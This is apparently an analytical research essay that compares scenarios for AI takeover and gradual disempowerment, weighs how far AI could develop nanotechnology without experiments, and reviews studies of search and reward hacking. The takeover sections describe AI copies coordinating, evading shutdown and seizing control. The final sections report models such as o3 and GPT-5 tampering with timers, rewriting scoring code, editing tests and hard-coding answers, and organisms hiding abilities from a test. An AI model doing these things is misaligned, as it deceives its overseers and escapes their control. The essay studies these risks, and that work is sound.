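In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Suppose a company trains a system that can do anything a person can do from a remote computer, about as well as a person. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it. Using another researcher's estimates of how much each requires, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. Even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, the copies would outnumber US service members by more than ten to one.

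The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that they want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it. They might recruit human allies, acquire property where nobody could switch them off, and build military strength there. An expert would recognise every part of this plan. The workforce would reach this size suddenly, since a few months earlier there were no human-level AI workers. The jump would be smaller if the previous model could already do 90% of a person's job, because companies would probably already be running millions of copies of it.

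Karnofsky expects some warning signs, such as scattered incidents in which AI systems cause trouble, but he doubts these would make the world stop using AI. He compares the situation to a civil war, in which rebels who expect to lose have reason to wait but can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

He also doubts that competition between AI companies would protect people, because different companies' AI systems might still join forces against humans. This assumption matters most, and he does not try to prove it in the essay. If each company's AI systems remained loyal to that company, hundreds of millions of them would not act together as a single enemy.

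### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI system tried to take it and no AI ability improved suddenly. In the paper's view, economies and governments serve human interests largely because they need humans. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and governments rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI does this work instead, people lose much of their power to bargain or refuse. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens, and often give them less say.

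Obvious remedies might move the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the government for money, but it would no longer need their taxes.

The early stages could look like success. The economy might grow rapidly, and in a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages are therefore poor evidence that people are keeping their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that influence more directly, through AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision.

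*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a gradual path to catastrophe in which more things visibly go wrong. Smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In the paper's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out large parts of three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and countries too distrustful to cooperate drift into war.

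The collapse is abrupt even though the damage behind it builds up over years. Chin gives a small real example, the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. After traders had spent years handing work over to algorithms, US shares briefly lost almost $1 trillion in value and then rebounded, all in less than half an hour. But the market recovered, and many societies have recovered from much worse disasters. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than past civilisations, and she cites COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread across the world, but weak evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years.

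These two gradual scenarios predict different early signs. Several years of strong growth with few accidents would fit the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe but would count against Kasirzadeh's.

### Where the five scenarios fit

| Scenario | Means | Arrival | Speed | Earliest visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Ordinary at first, exotic after it escapes human control | Sudden | It begins its escape soon after training | Its developers cannot interpret its thinking |
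| OpenBrain | Mostly ordinary | Gradual inside the company, sudden outside it | Nine months from superhuman programmer to superintelligence | Hacking skill, then fabricated data |
| Hundreds of millions of copies | Ordinary | Sudden growth in numbers | Rapid once the copies see a chance to win | Scattered incidents |
| Gradual disempowerment | Ordinary | Gradual | No fixed timetable | AI takes a growing share of income and decisions |
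| The blackout of 2040 | Ordinary | Gradual | A decade or more of damage, then rapid collapse | Frequent fraud, security breaches and job losses |

None of the five scenarios combines exotic means with gradual arrival, although Christiano's expectation that weaker feats would precede nanotechnology fits that combination. This may be because such a scenario is hard to write. Its author would have to explain why people who had watched AI systems do astonishing things for years didn't respond.

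In all five scenarios, humans lose control through methods that experts would understand. This is only weak evidence that a real takeover would happen that way, because authors can describe only methods they can think of, and they want their scenarios to be believable. *AI 2027* leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, partly because readers would be sceptical.

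### What people do in the meantime

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios leave out social conflict. He argues that in both, each change makes the next one worse and hardly anyone fights back. But English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička can imagine a similar conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs or their independence. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were.

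People might even react before superintelligence exists. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, a sharp break in how society behaves because people expect a technological one. A bank run works in a similar way, since customers who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people feared superintelligence, however, they might prevent anyone from building it.

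Jedlička is right that resistance gets little attention in the gradual scenarios, but his examples also show its limits. Although the Luddites did not stop the machines, factory owners still needed workers, which later made trade unions' strikes effective. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would take away that leverage, and AI-assisted police might break up protests before they grew. Resistance would then be most likely to succeed early on, while strikes still cost employers money. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

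Kraus complains that the Sable story, one of the sudden scenarios, assumes society will "sleepwalk" into superintelligence. In the story, Sable's developers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and no country has meaningful AI regulation. Kraus thinks job losses, scams and other visible harms could alarm the public well before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity responds badly to shocks. Kraus considers that claim too sweeping to accept without much more evidence.

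*AI 2027* gives people a larger role. Thousands protest in Washington, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The committee would have decided against Agent-4 if two members had changed their votes, and the scenario has a second ending in which OpenBrain slows down. In the first ending, resistance fades because AI systems manage the economy so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. Jedlička's objection applies here too, since people may resent losing their independence even if they are well paid.

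The same group has since written scenarios in which people act differently. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong rivals that are only a month behind. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes what the group thinks should happen. In Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox's summary, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment. The scenario is not evidence that governments would agree to such a deal.

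### Signs that people can check

Many early signs fit more than one scenario. An AI system stealing its own weights could be the start of the Sable story or one of Karnofsky's scattered incidents. A sign is evidence for one scenario over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second.

The absence of signs can also be evidence. Suppose that a world heading for an ordinary, gradual catastrophe has a 95% chance of at least one serious AI incident in a given year, and a world heading for an exotic, sudden one has a 50% chance. A year without serious incidents then has a 5% chance in the first world and a 50% chance in the second, so it raises the odds of the second relative to the first by a factor of ten. A quiet year also makes it more likely that there is no danger at all, but it is not entirely reassuring. In practice, AI companies have already reported incidents,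 and it matters more whether these are growing faster than the use of AI.

Some of these signs would appear first inside AI companies. Sable's developers and OpenBrain's staff had evidence that the public lacked, so outsiders can apply the tests below properly only if companies share results from their unreleased systems.

| Means and arrival | First sign to expect | What would count against it |
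|---|---|---|
| Exotic and sudden | Little or no warning; the first clear sign may come too late for people to respond | For years, AI systems far better than humans at most tasks use only methods that experts can follow, and tests of weaker systems correctly predict what stronger ones can do |
| Exotic and gradual | Astonishing but harmless feats, such as a new material that works for reasons no scientist can explain | AI systems become able to cause a catastrophe without any such feats beforehand |
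| Ordinary and sudden | A familiar skill, such as hacking, jumps far ahead of its trend between one model and the next | Several generations of models, including unreleased ones, score close to forecasts that people made in advance |
| Ordinary and gradual | Many small incidents, while people depend on AI for more and more work and decisions | Serious incidents become rarer as use grows, and people keep their share of income and decisions as AI improves |

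## Engineering analysis: how far thinking can replace experiment

Molecular nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's usual example of exotic means, builds machines by placing individual molecules in chosen positions. If a superintelligence could develop it mostly by thinking, people might see nothing until the machines worked, but if it needed years of laboratory work, they would have that long to notice. Chemists and engineers can help judge which is more likely, because they know what has stopped them so far.

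### What nanotechnologists propose

Drexler set out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). His preferred route begins with soft materials such as proteins and DNA, which fold or assemble themselves into useful shapes. Engineers would build machines from these materials and use them to make smaller, stiffer machines, held together throughout by covalent bonds, as diamond is. In a method called mechanosynthesis, the stiff machines would then push reactive molecules into place one after another, instead of relying on chance collisions as ordinary chemistry does.

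Drexler thought mature versions could, among other things, assemble a 1-kilogram object in under three hours, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the idea about a decade ago. Some researchers would rather skip the soft stage and move atoms with the tip of a scanning probe microscope, as IBM researchers did when they spelled out their company's name with individual atoms.

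### What living cells prove

Every living cell contains programmable molecular machinery. Its ribosomes join amino acids in the order specified by RNA, and can make almost any protein the cell needs. Proteins also help build materials that are not made only of protein, such as bone and wood. Algae are microscopic factories that run on sunlight, and a population can double in less than a day. So tiny machines that copy themselves are physically possible.

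*If Anyone Builds It* argues that engineers could do much better than cells. The forces that keep a protein folded are at least ten times weaker than covalent bonds, and perhaps hundreds of times. Weak forces help proteins evolve, because a random change to a loosely held molecule often produces a slightly different one that still works. Unlike evolution, engineers could also build things that are useless until complete, such as a molecular arm.

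One example is an artificial red blood cell that the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It would be a diamond or sapphire pressure tank a thousandth of a millimetre across, and he calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume. Someone with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours. Nobody has built one, and according to the book's website, a first design this unusual would almost certainly run into problems.

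Cells show only that soft machines can work, mostly in water and at moderate temperatures. They don't show that anyone can get from soft machines to hard ones, and Richard Jones, a physicist whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, doubted that anyone could. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations and identified no specific technical flaw, but it concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of the manufacturing he proposed "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." We also can't tell from cells how long the work would take. People could see from birds that flight was possible long before the Wright brothers built their aeroplane.

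Experiments on the hard route have gone badly. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began a project to test mechanosynthesis on diamond. After ten months his group had a few blurred images of the surface. The microscope's tip kept losing its shape, and to restore it the group had to move it to a metal sample and back. They switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with. Theorists had already published detailed calculations of how a tip could place carbon atoms on diamond, but these were no help while the group couldn't see the surface clearly.

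### What simulation costs

Physicists know the equations that govern atoms and electrons extremely well, so in principle a computer could replace the laboratory. But solving them exactly takes too much computation for all but the smallest molecules, so chemists use approximations. With one popular method, density functional theory, the computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. If a calculation for 100 atoms takes an hour, one for 1,000 atoms takes about six weeks, and one for a ribosome, which has more than 100,000 atoms, takes over 100,000 years.

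Computing time grows even faster with molecule size for more accurate methods. One method that chemists often treat as the standard of accuracy takes time that grows as n⁷, so a molecule ten times larger takes ten million times as long. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle a molecule ten times as large with the n³ method, but only 2.7 times as large with the n⁷ method.

All this computation covers a single arrangement of atoms, but the atoms in a working machine move, so the calculation has to be repeated as they do. Programs that simulate moving molecules usually advance by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time. Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo around cells, takes up to 200 steps a second. Simulating one step at that speed would mean repeating the calculation about five trillion times.

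The faster methods also leave out important forces. Simple versions of density functional theory largely miss van der Waals forces, the weak attractions that help keep proteins folded and could make tiny machine parts stick together. Chemists add corrections for this, but they check the corrections against molecules that have been measured. For a surface nobody has made, they have no measurements to check against, so the program may give a precise answer that is wrong.

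*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* similarly argues that a good engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it, whereas nobody has tested the parts of a nanomachine. The essay concludes that even a superintelligence would need excellent laboratories, which humans currently run. It could not easily disguise this work as other research, because experiments on other subjects would not produce the data it needed. According to the essay, people could probably delay such machines by years if they wanted to, though better robots and more automated factories could change this.

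### Predicting without solving the physics

Yudkowsky replied that people had made the same kind of argument about proteins. In 2008, he recalls, they told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins well without simulating the folding, using patterns it had learned from shapes that biologists had already measured. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) credits AlphaFold with predicting more than 200 million structures, which would have taken experimenters millions of working years to determine.

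He also pointed out that a designer doesn't have to predict how every protein folds, only the ones she uses. In 2008 he had claimed only that a superintelligence could find special proteins that fold in unusually predictable ways. The point about designers seems right, and it applies well beyond proteins. For example, an architect can design a steel frame without being able to calculate how a heap of rubble will settle.

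But AlphaFold also supports the sceptics, because it learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and no such collection exists for diamond machinery. Where data are plentiful, though, predictions about what AI can't do have turned out wrong. One commenter on the essay objected that AlphaFold was nowhere near predicting how proteins fold when they interact, but AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the joint structure of many interacting proteins.

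Engineers have always worked with incomplete knowledge. Drexler, quoted by another commenter, observes that engineers look up the strength of a grade of steel in a table, or measure it by pulling a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics. They can then use that figure to design any number of bridges. Chip designers similarly simulate one transistor in detail, then treat it as a simple component in a much larger circuit.

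This could avoid much of the n³ problem. Suppose a machine of 100,000 atoms consists of 100 identical parts with 1,000 atoms each. Simulating the whole machine would take over 100,000 years at the rate above, but simulating one part would take six weeks. The shortcut works only if the parts affect one another in simple ways, which is doubtful for parts small enough to stick together. Drexler's designs use stiff materials partly because stiff parts are easier to predict.

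A superintelligence could also try several designs in case one failed. If each of five designs has a 30% chance of working, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is 83%. But if all five depend on the same mistaken estimate of a force, trying the other four does not raise the chance of success.

### A thousand experiments, one a day

*If Anyone Builds It* guesses that nanotechnology is mostly a problem of thinking, and that testing need not take very long. It also suggests that a superintelligence could think at least 10,000 times as fast as a human. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the first guess.

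Suppose a project needs 1,000 experiments. Each takes a day, and nobody can plan one without the result of the one before. Human researchers spend four days after each experiment working out what it means and what to try next, so the project takes 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years. A system that thinks 10,000 times faster does those four days of thinking in 35 seconds. But the experiments still take 1,000 days, so the project takes about two years and nine months, which is only five times faster.

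The system can also save time by running experiments in parallel. Suppose each experiment takes a day and tests whether a material melts below a chosen temperature, which halves the range of possible melting points. Five of these in a row narrow the range to a thirty-second of its original width. A laboratory with 31 ovens can narrow it as much in one day by testing 31 evenly spaced temperatures at once. This takes 26 more tests but saves four days. If the whole project works like this, it takes 200 days instead of 1,000.

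Better prediction helps too. If the system can work out nine results in ten without doing the experiment, only 100 experiments remain.

| How the project runs | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, one experiment at a time | 5,000 | 1 |
| Thinking 10,000 times faster | 1,000 | 5 |
| Faster thinking, 31 experiments at once | 200 | 25 |
| Faster thinking, nine results in ten predicted | 100 | 50 |
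| All three | 20 | 250 |

Humans can also buy 31 ovens, so not all of this is due to the AI system. Prediction is also risky. If the system skips 900 experiments and each of its predictions is 99% reliable, about nine of them will be wrong, and identifying those will take more experiments.

But a system this fast has 27 years to think during each one-day experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI systems to use that time well. If laboratory work were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. A human team that needed 1,000 experiments would probably waste many of them on mistakes that more careful thought would have caught.

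Thinking can't fully replace experiment, because an experiment with two possible results gives at most one bit of information, however clever the experimenter is. If a design depends on 1,000 unknown yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false and independent of the others, nobody can count on learning them all in fewer than 1,000 such experiments. But facts about nature are rarely so independent, and a single microscope image can contain millions of bits. The number of experiments a project needs therefore depends on how much of the answer existing data already contain, which is what people disagree about in the case of nanotechnology.

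MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, even if experiments slow some fields down, partly because fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, would raise the average. A higher average would not make an experimental result on diamond arrive any sooner. They also consider a more pessimistic model, in which experiments must wait for one another, so extra researchers run out of useful work. In that model, ten million times as much research effort makes technology improve only about 13 times as fast. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear, especially if good ideas also get harder to find.

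The calculation also affects how much warning people would get. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that dangerous progress in nanotechnology was extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless it happened in a secret crash programme. That is reasonable if a project takes 14 years, but watching closely would help much less if it takes 20 days.

### Moving things around

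After designing a machine that works, a superintelligent system would still have to build it in large numbers. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, argues that people who predict human extinction skip this step. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts that machines could outperform the best humans. He complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and two or three vague paragraphs on how everybody dies. He mainly criticizes the ending of *AI 2027*.

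He objects that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught. He thinks people miss this because they treat the physical world as a chessboard, where the cleverer player always finds a way to win.

geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, makes a similar case from experience, having run a company that sells a device about as complicated as a phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, or a device fails at random after 20 minutes. A cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat, and a chip takes three months to make. If each new chip design depended on tests of the last, even an infinitely fast thinker could try only four a year.

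Some of these delays depend on money as well as physics. Air freight is faster than sea freight, and chip factories can rush an urgent batch. Working out why a device fails after 20 minutes also depends partly on thinking. But geohot is right that a company can't remove such delays just by hiring smarter people, and 1,000 chip designs made one after another would take 250 years.

Kaveh's point about secrecy is weaker against *AI 2027* than it looks, because people in that scenario welcome the factories and only the final attack has to be hidden. His point about materials is stronger, since *AI 2027* acknowledges that its robot factories may grow faster than is possible. Even so, his argument counts more against extinction by 2030 than against loss of control by then, because an AI system that had gained control of governments could leave humans working in the mines and ports for decades.

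The strength of the argument about materials depends largely on how quickly an automated industry could double in size. Over four years, an industry that doubled every year would become 16 times as large, while one that doubled every three months would become about 65,000 times as large if nothing else ran short first. Kaveh and his opponents could make progress by estimating the doubling time.

### One technology at a time

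Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes that researchers do this sort of work much more often. It argues that people have thought hard about how capable AI could become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It suggests defining one technology exactly, stating what the AI systems can do, and then estimating how long they would take to build it or what resources they would need. The only public example it identifies is a study by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot workers and found that the system could double in size within weeks. If he is right, energy supply, at least, would not hold back a machine economy for long.

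For nanotechnology, an analyst might define the goal as a stiff machine of 10,000 atoms that can build a copy of itself, and assume 100 automated laboratories and a million AI systems, each as good as the best human chemists and ten times as fast. The analyst would then list the experiments and work out which ones have to wait for others. Changing the assumptions would show whether more laboratories or faster thinking made the bigger difference. Nobody appears to have published such a list.

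This kind of work has succeeded before. In 1903 the Russian rocket scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could get a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket got there. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communication satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they worked, and that a list of failures might look much worse. Such forecasts are also incomplete. Engineers could use Tsiolkovsky's equation to choose a fuel, but not to predict how many rockets would explode during development.

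Epoch AI argues that people can estimate what systems weaker than a superintelligence could do. This is its reply to the common objection that nobody can estimate what a superintelligence itself could do, because nobody knows how it would think. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology within three years, a billion much cleverer ones could presumably do it at least as quickly, so three years would be an upper limit. The estimate gives no lower limit, because even if the expert-level systems would need 30 years, the cleverer ones might find a quicker way.

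Lower limits have to come from requirements that intelligence cannot reduce, such as the time a crystal takes to grow or the energy needed to break a bond. Engineers can be very confident about these limits, but only for a particular method. Moriarty's ten months with diamond are a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon build machines by placing carbon atoms on diamond with a microscope tip. They are a much weaker reason to doubt that someone could redesign a bacterium, which already copies itself without one.

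## Experiments: what search and trained agents actually find

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer design a circuit by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a grid of cells that software could connect in different ways. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells and wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. This would have been easy with a clock, but he allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the signals lasts roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

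In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) represented each design as a string of 1,800 bits. The computer started with 50 random strings and tested each one on the chip. It then bred the next 50 mainly from the better ones, mixing them and changing two or three bits in each. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit appeared to work perfectly. The computer had tried at most 250,000 of about 10⁵⁴² possible designs.

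Thompson found that the circuit used only 32 of the cells. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them at a fixed value. He suspected that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

An engineer who saw this layout in advance could not have predicted whether it would work without equations for every piece of metal and silicon involved. The circuit therefore counts as exotic, even though it depended on no unknown law of physics and a very simple search found it. The search tested every design on a real chip and kept whatever worked, so it could use effects that no one had modelled.

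The circuit was also somewhat sensitive to temperature and to its position on the chip. It worked across the 10-degree temperature range that had occurred during the search, but it made occasional errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

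The search reached this strange design through small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so slightly better designs got no credit. He succeeded with a score that rewarded small gains. After 220 generations, the best circuit did little more than copy its input to its output.

### Stories from digital evolution

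*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects Thompson's circuit and 31 other stories from researchers who breed programs, robots and simulated creatures. Many describe reward hacks. Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would walk. Instead they evolved tall bodies and fell over. In another project, a program meant to repair a faulty sorting program made it return an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

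Some searches exploited errors in a simulator. A team looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got one with all the atoms at a single point. Another researcher wanted a system that would stop aircraft gently as they landed on a ship. The search produced a solution with an enormous braking force, which resulted in a number too large for the computer to store. The simulator treated that number as zero, so the landing got a perfect score.

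These plans were unintended, but anyone who saw them beforehand could have understood them. The simulator errors are little evidence of what a superintelligence could do with physical objects, because a real aircraft would break. But a program can exploit real mistakes in other software. In a tournament of a game like tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, one program won many games by playing extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to store a board that included the distant move, and crashed.

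A few searches reached the intended goal in a way nobody had considered. In one, researchers looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with each foot on the ground for different fractions of the time. They thought it couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search found that it could flip over and walk on its elbows. In another experiment, simple robots often reached a light by spinning instead of steering towards it. Spinning worked better at high speed and coped better with differences between robots, although it looked inefficient. An engineer could see from a sketch why both methods work.

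The story that matters most for early warning comes from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying when they met them, but they still copied quickly outside the test. When Ofria varied the inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes did the work that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by luck.

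These organisms could not plan, so hiding an ability requires no intention to deceive. Christiano expects training to select against systems that hold back, but Ofria's test selected for holding back because it removed organisms that did well. If developers discarded or retrained every AI model that showed a dangerous ability in a test, they could create a similar pressure to hide it.

We can't tell from these stories how often machine search produces surprises, because Lehman and colleagues selected them from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Those 90 surprises could have come from 900 experiments, a rate of one in ten, or from 900,000, a rate of one in 10,000. Stories also tend to become exaggerated when people retell them. Lehman and colleagues write that Thompson's circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, which makes it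 sound more delicate than the 10-degree range Thompson reported.

### Urania's detectors

A more recent search produced designs that experts found much harder to understand. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes Urania, a program that searches for better gravitational-wave detectors. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, detects them by bouncing laser beams along two four-kilometre arms and comparing the arms' lengths.

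Detector designs are hard to search because a layout either contains a mirror in a given place or doesn't, and just ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts. Krenn and colleagues got round this by simulating a grid full of mirrors and beam splitters, with up to 187 adjustable numbers in its smallest version. Making a mirror completely transparent effectively removes it. Their program, Urania, could therefore turn one layout into another by changing the numbers gradually, so local search could move between designs that would otherwise have been separate.

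Urania ran 1,000 local searches at a time. Each started from a design in a shared pool, with better designs more likely to be chosen, and added a little random noise to help it escape poor local optima. If the search improved the design, the new version replaced the old one. Separate routines removed parts that made no difference. The whole effort took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor. The search space probably had a great many local optima, since *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) reports that changing one number can alter a detector's quality by several orders of magnitude.

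Urania's scores hardly improved for long periods, then rose rapidly when it reached a new strategy. Someone who watched only the scores would have had little warning of these jumps, even though the program was making small changes throughout. This is an example of sudden gains from local search, but it concerns the design of a single device, and the abilities of AI models may not develop the same way.

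Krenn and colleagues published 50 designs that they count as superior, although their breakdown by purpose adds up to 59. They compared the designs with LIGO Voyager, a planned upgrade, after adjusting more than 50 of Voyager's settings to suit each purpose. A new design therefore needed a better layout, not just better settings, to beat it. The best design for a broad range of frequencies was up to 4.2 times as sensitive as the adjusted Voyager. For signals from just after two neutron stars merge, the best design was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. It could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away, covering about 69 times the volume of space.

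All these figures come from simulation, and the main comparisons leave out thermal noise, the tiny movements of warm mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated this noise for simplified versions of their designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities between mirrors, so they had to search again with a longer minimum cavity length. One design would still need better coatings to achieve its full benefit. The score in *ADAPT for Science* (2026), in which a group of AI agents works on similar detectors, also leaves out thermal noise.

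Rana Adhikari, who led the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s, gives a much smaller estimate for the real observatory. He says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that LIGO would have been 10–15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known the program's ideas. That gain would still have let it detect roughly a third to a half more events.

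Urania could also exploit its score. Krenn and colleagues measured each detector at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the program produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies but not between them.

### How alien the designs were

Adhikari says the first designs looked like "alien things" with no sense of symmetry, and that he would have called one ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. His team took months to understand one design, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the detector measured it. They concluded that the design probably used principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had ever tried in an experiment.

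Other designs also contained known ideas. Krenn and colleagues trace part of the broadband design to an existing proposal for reading out the signal, and they note that its way of feeding in laser light resembles one first proposed by the physicist Ronald Drever. Yet the team's conference abstract, also titled *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, refers to "entirely new physics ideas". Some may well be new, since *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, reports that many of the tricks are still completely alien to the researchers.

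But Urania could not have discovered a new law of physics, because its simulator contained only the laws people had programmed into it. Urania could combine those laws in new ways or exploit mistakes in the program. Thompson's search tested its designs on real silicon, so it could in principle have used a law that nobody knew. To use unknown physics, an AI system would likewise have to look for it in measurements of the real world.

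Whether the detector counts as exotic depends on how much time an expert has to study it. Adhikari would have rejected it at first sight, but after months of study he could explain it with published physics. A delay of months hardly matters for an observatory that takes years to build, but people might not have that long in a conflict with a superintelligence. Without that time, a plan that used only known principles could be as hard to counter as one that used unknown physics.

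People can sometimes check a strange design before anyone builds it. Quanta Magazine describes another of Krenn's programs, which designs experiments with light. It produced a new design for entanglement swapping, which creates a quantum link between two particles that have never interacted. The layout looked nothing like the standard one from 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. But it used ideas from a separate area of optics and was simpler than the standard layout. His team proved mathematically that it should work, and in December 2024 a group led from Nanjing University built it and confirmed that it worked.

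This is evidence against the claim that people could never check a plan they could not have invented. The evidence is strongest for fields like optics, where physicists trust their equations. People have no comparable equations for politics or the behaviour of a cell.

### How trained agents cheat

Urania's only information was its score. An agent built on a language model has also been trained on a great deal of human writing, so it may have learned what a test is and how programmers have fooled tests. Researchers have studied reward hacking by these agents mostly in programming, where a computer can grade the work.

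METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 cheated on research-engineering tasks. METR counted reward hacks in 39 of 128 runs. On one task, which rewarded a fast program, o3 cheated in all 21 runs by calculating the answer in advance and storing it. In other runs it tampered with the timer or replaced the scoring code with code that always awarded full marks. o3 cheated over 43 times as often on these tasks as on another set, perhaps because here it could read the whole scoring function.

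It is often hard to tell whether a passing solution is honest, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that no honest solution can pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that doubles a number, while one test requires that doubling 2 gives 5. A correct function fails that test, so any program that passes all the tests must break the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks taken from real software projects, but only 2.9% of a set of shorter puzzles.

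The models cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Some wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it. Some returned an object that would compare as equal to anything. Others counted how often the test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly. The last two methods are ingenious, but an experienced programmer who saw the code would understand why the tests passed.

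Cheating rates also depend heavily on the instructions. On a set of puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% when told to stop and explain any faulty test. On a harder set, it cheated 54% of the time even under strict instructions, but 9% when it could end the task by asking for human help. A cheating rate measured in one situation may therefore be very different in another.

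*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger projects, the largest of which was an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked that the features worked together. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones. One agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Instead, it wrote a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests.

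Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. The difference exceeded by only one run in ten grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. But this measure also counts honest failure, because an agent that tries and fails to make its features work together will show the same difference as one that deliberately memorises the tests.

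### Cheating that spreads between agents

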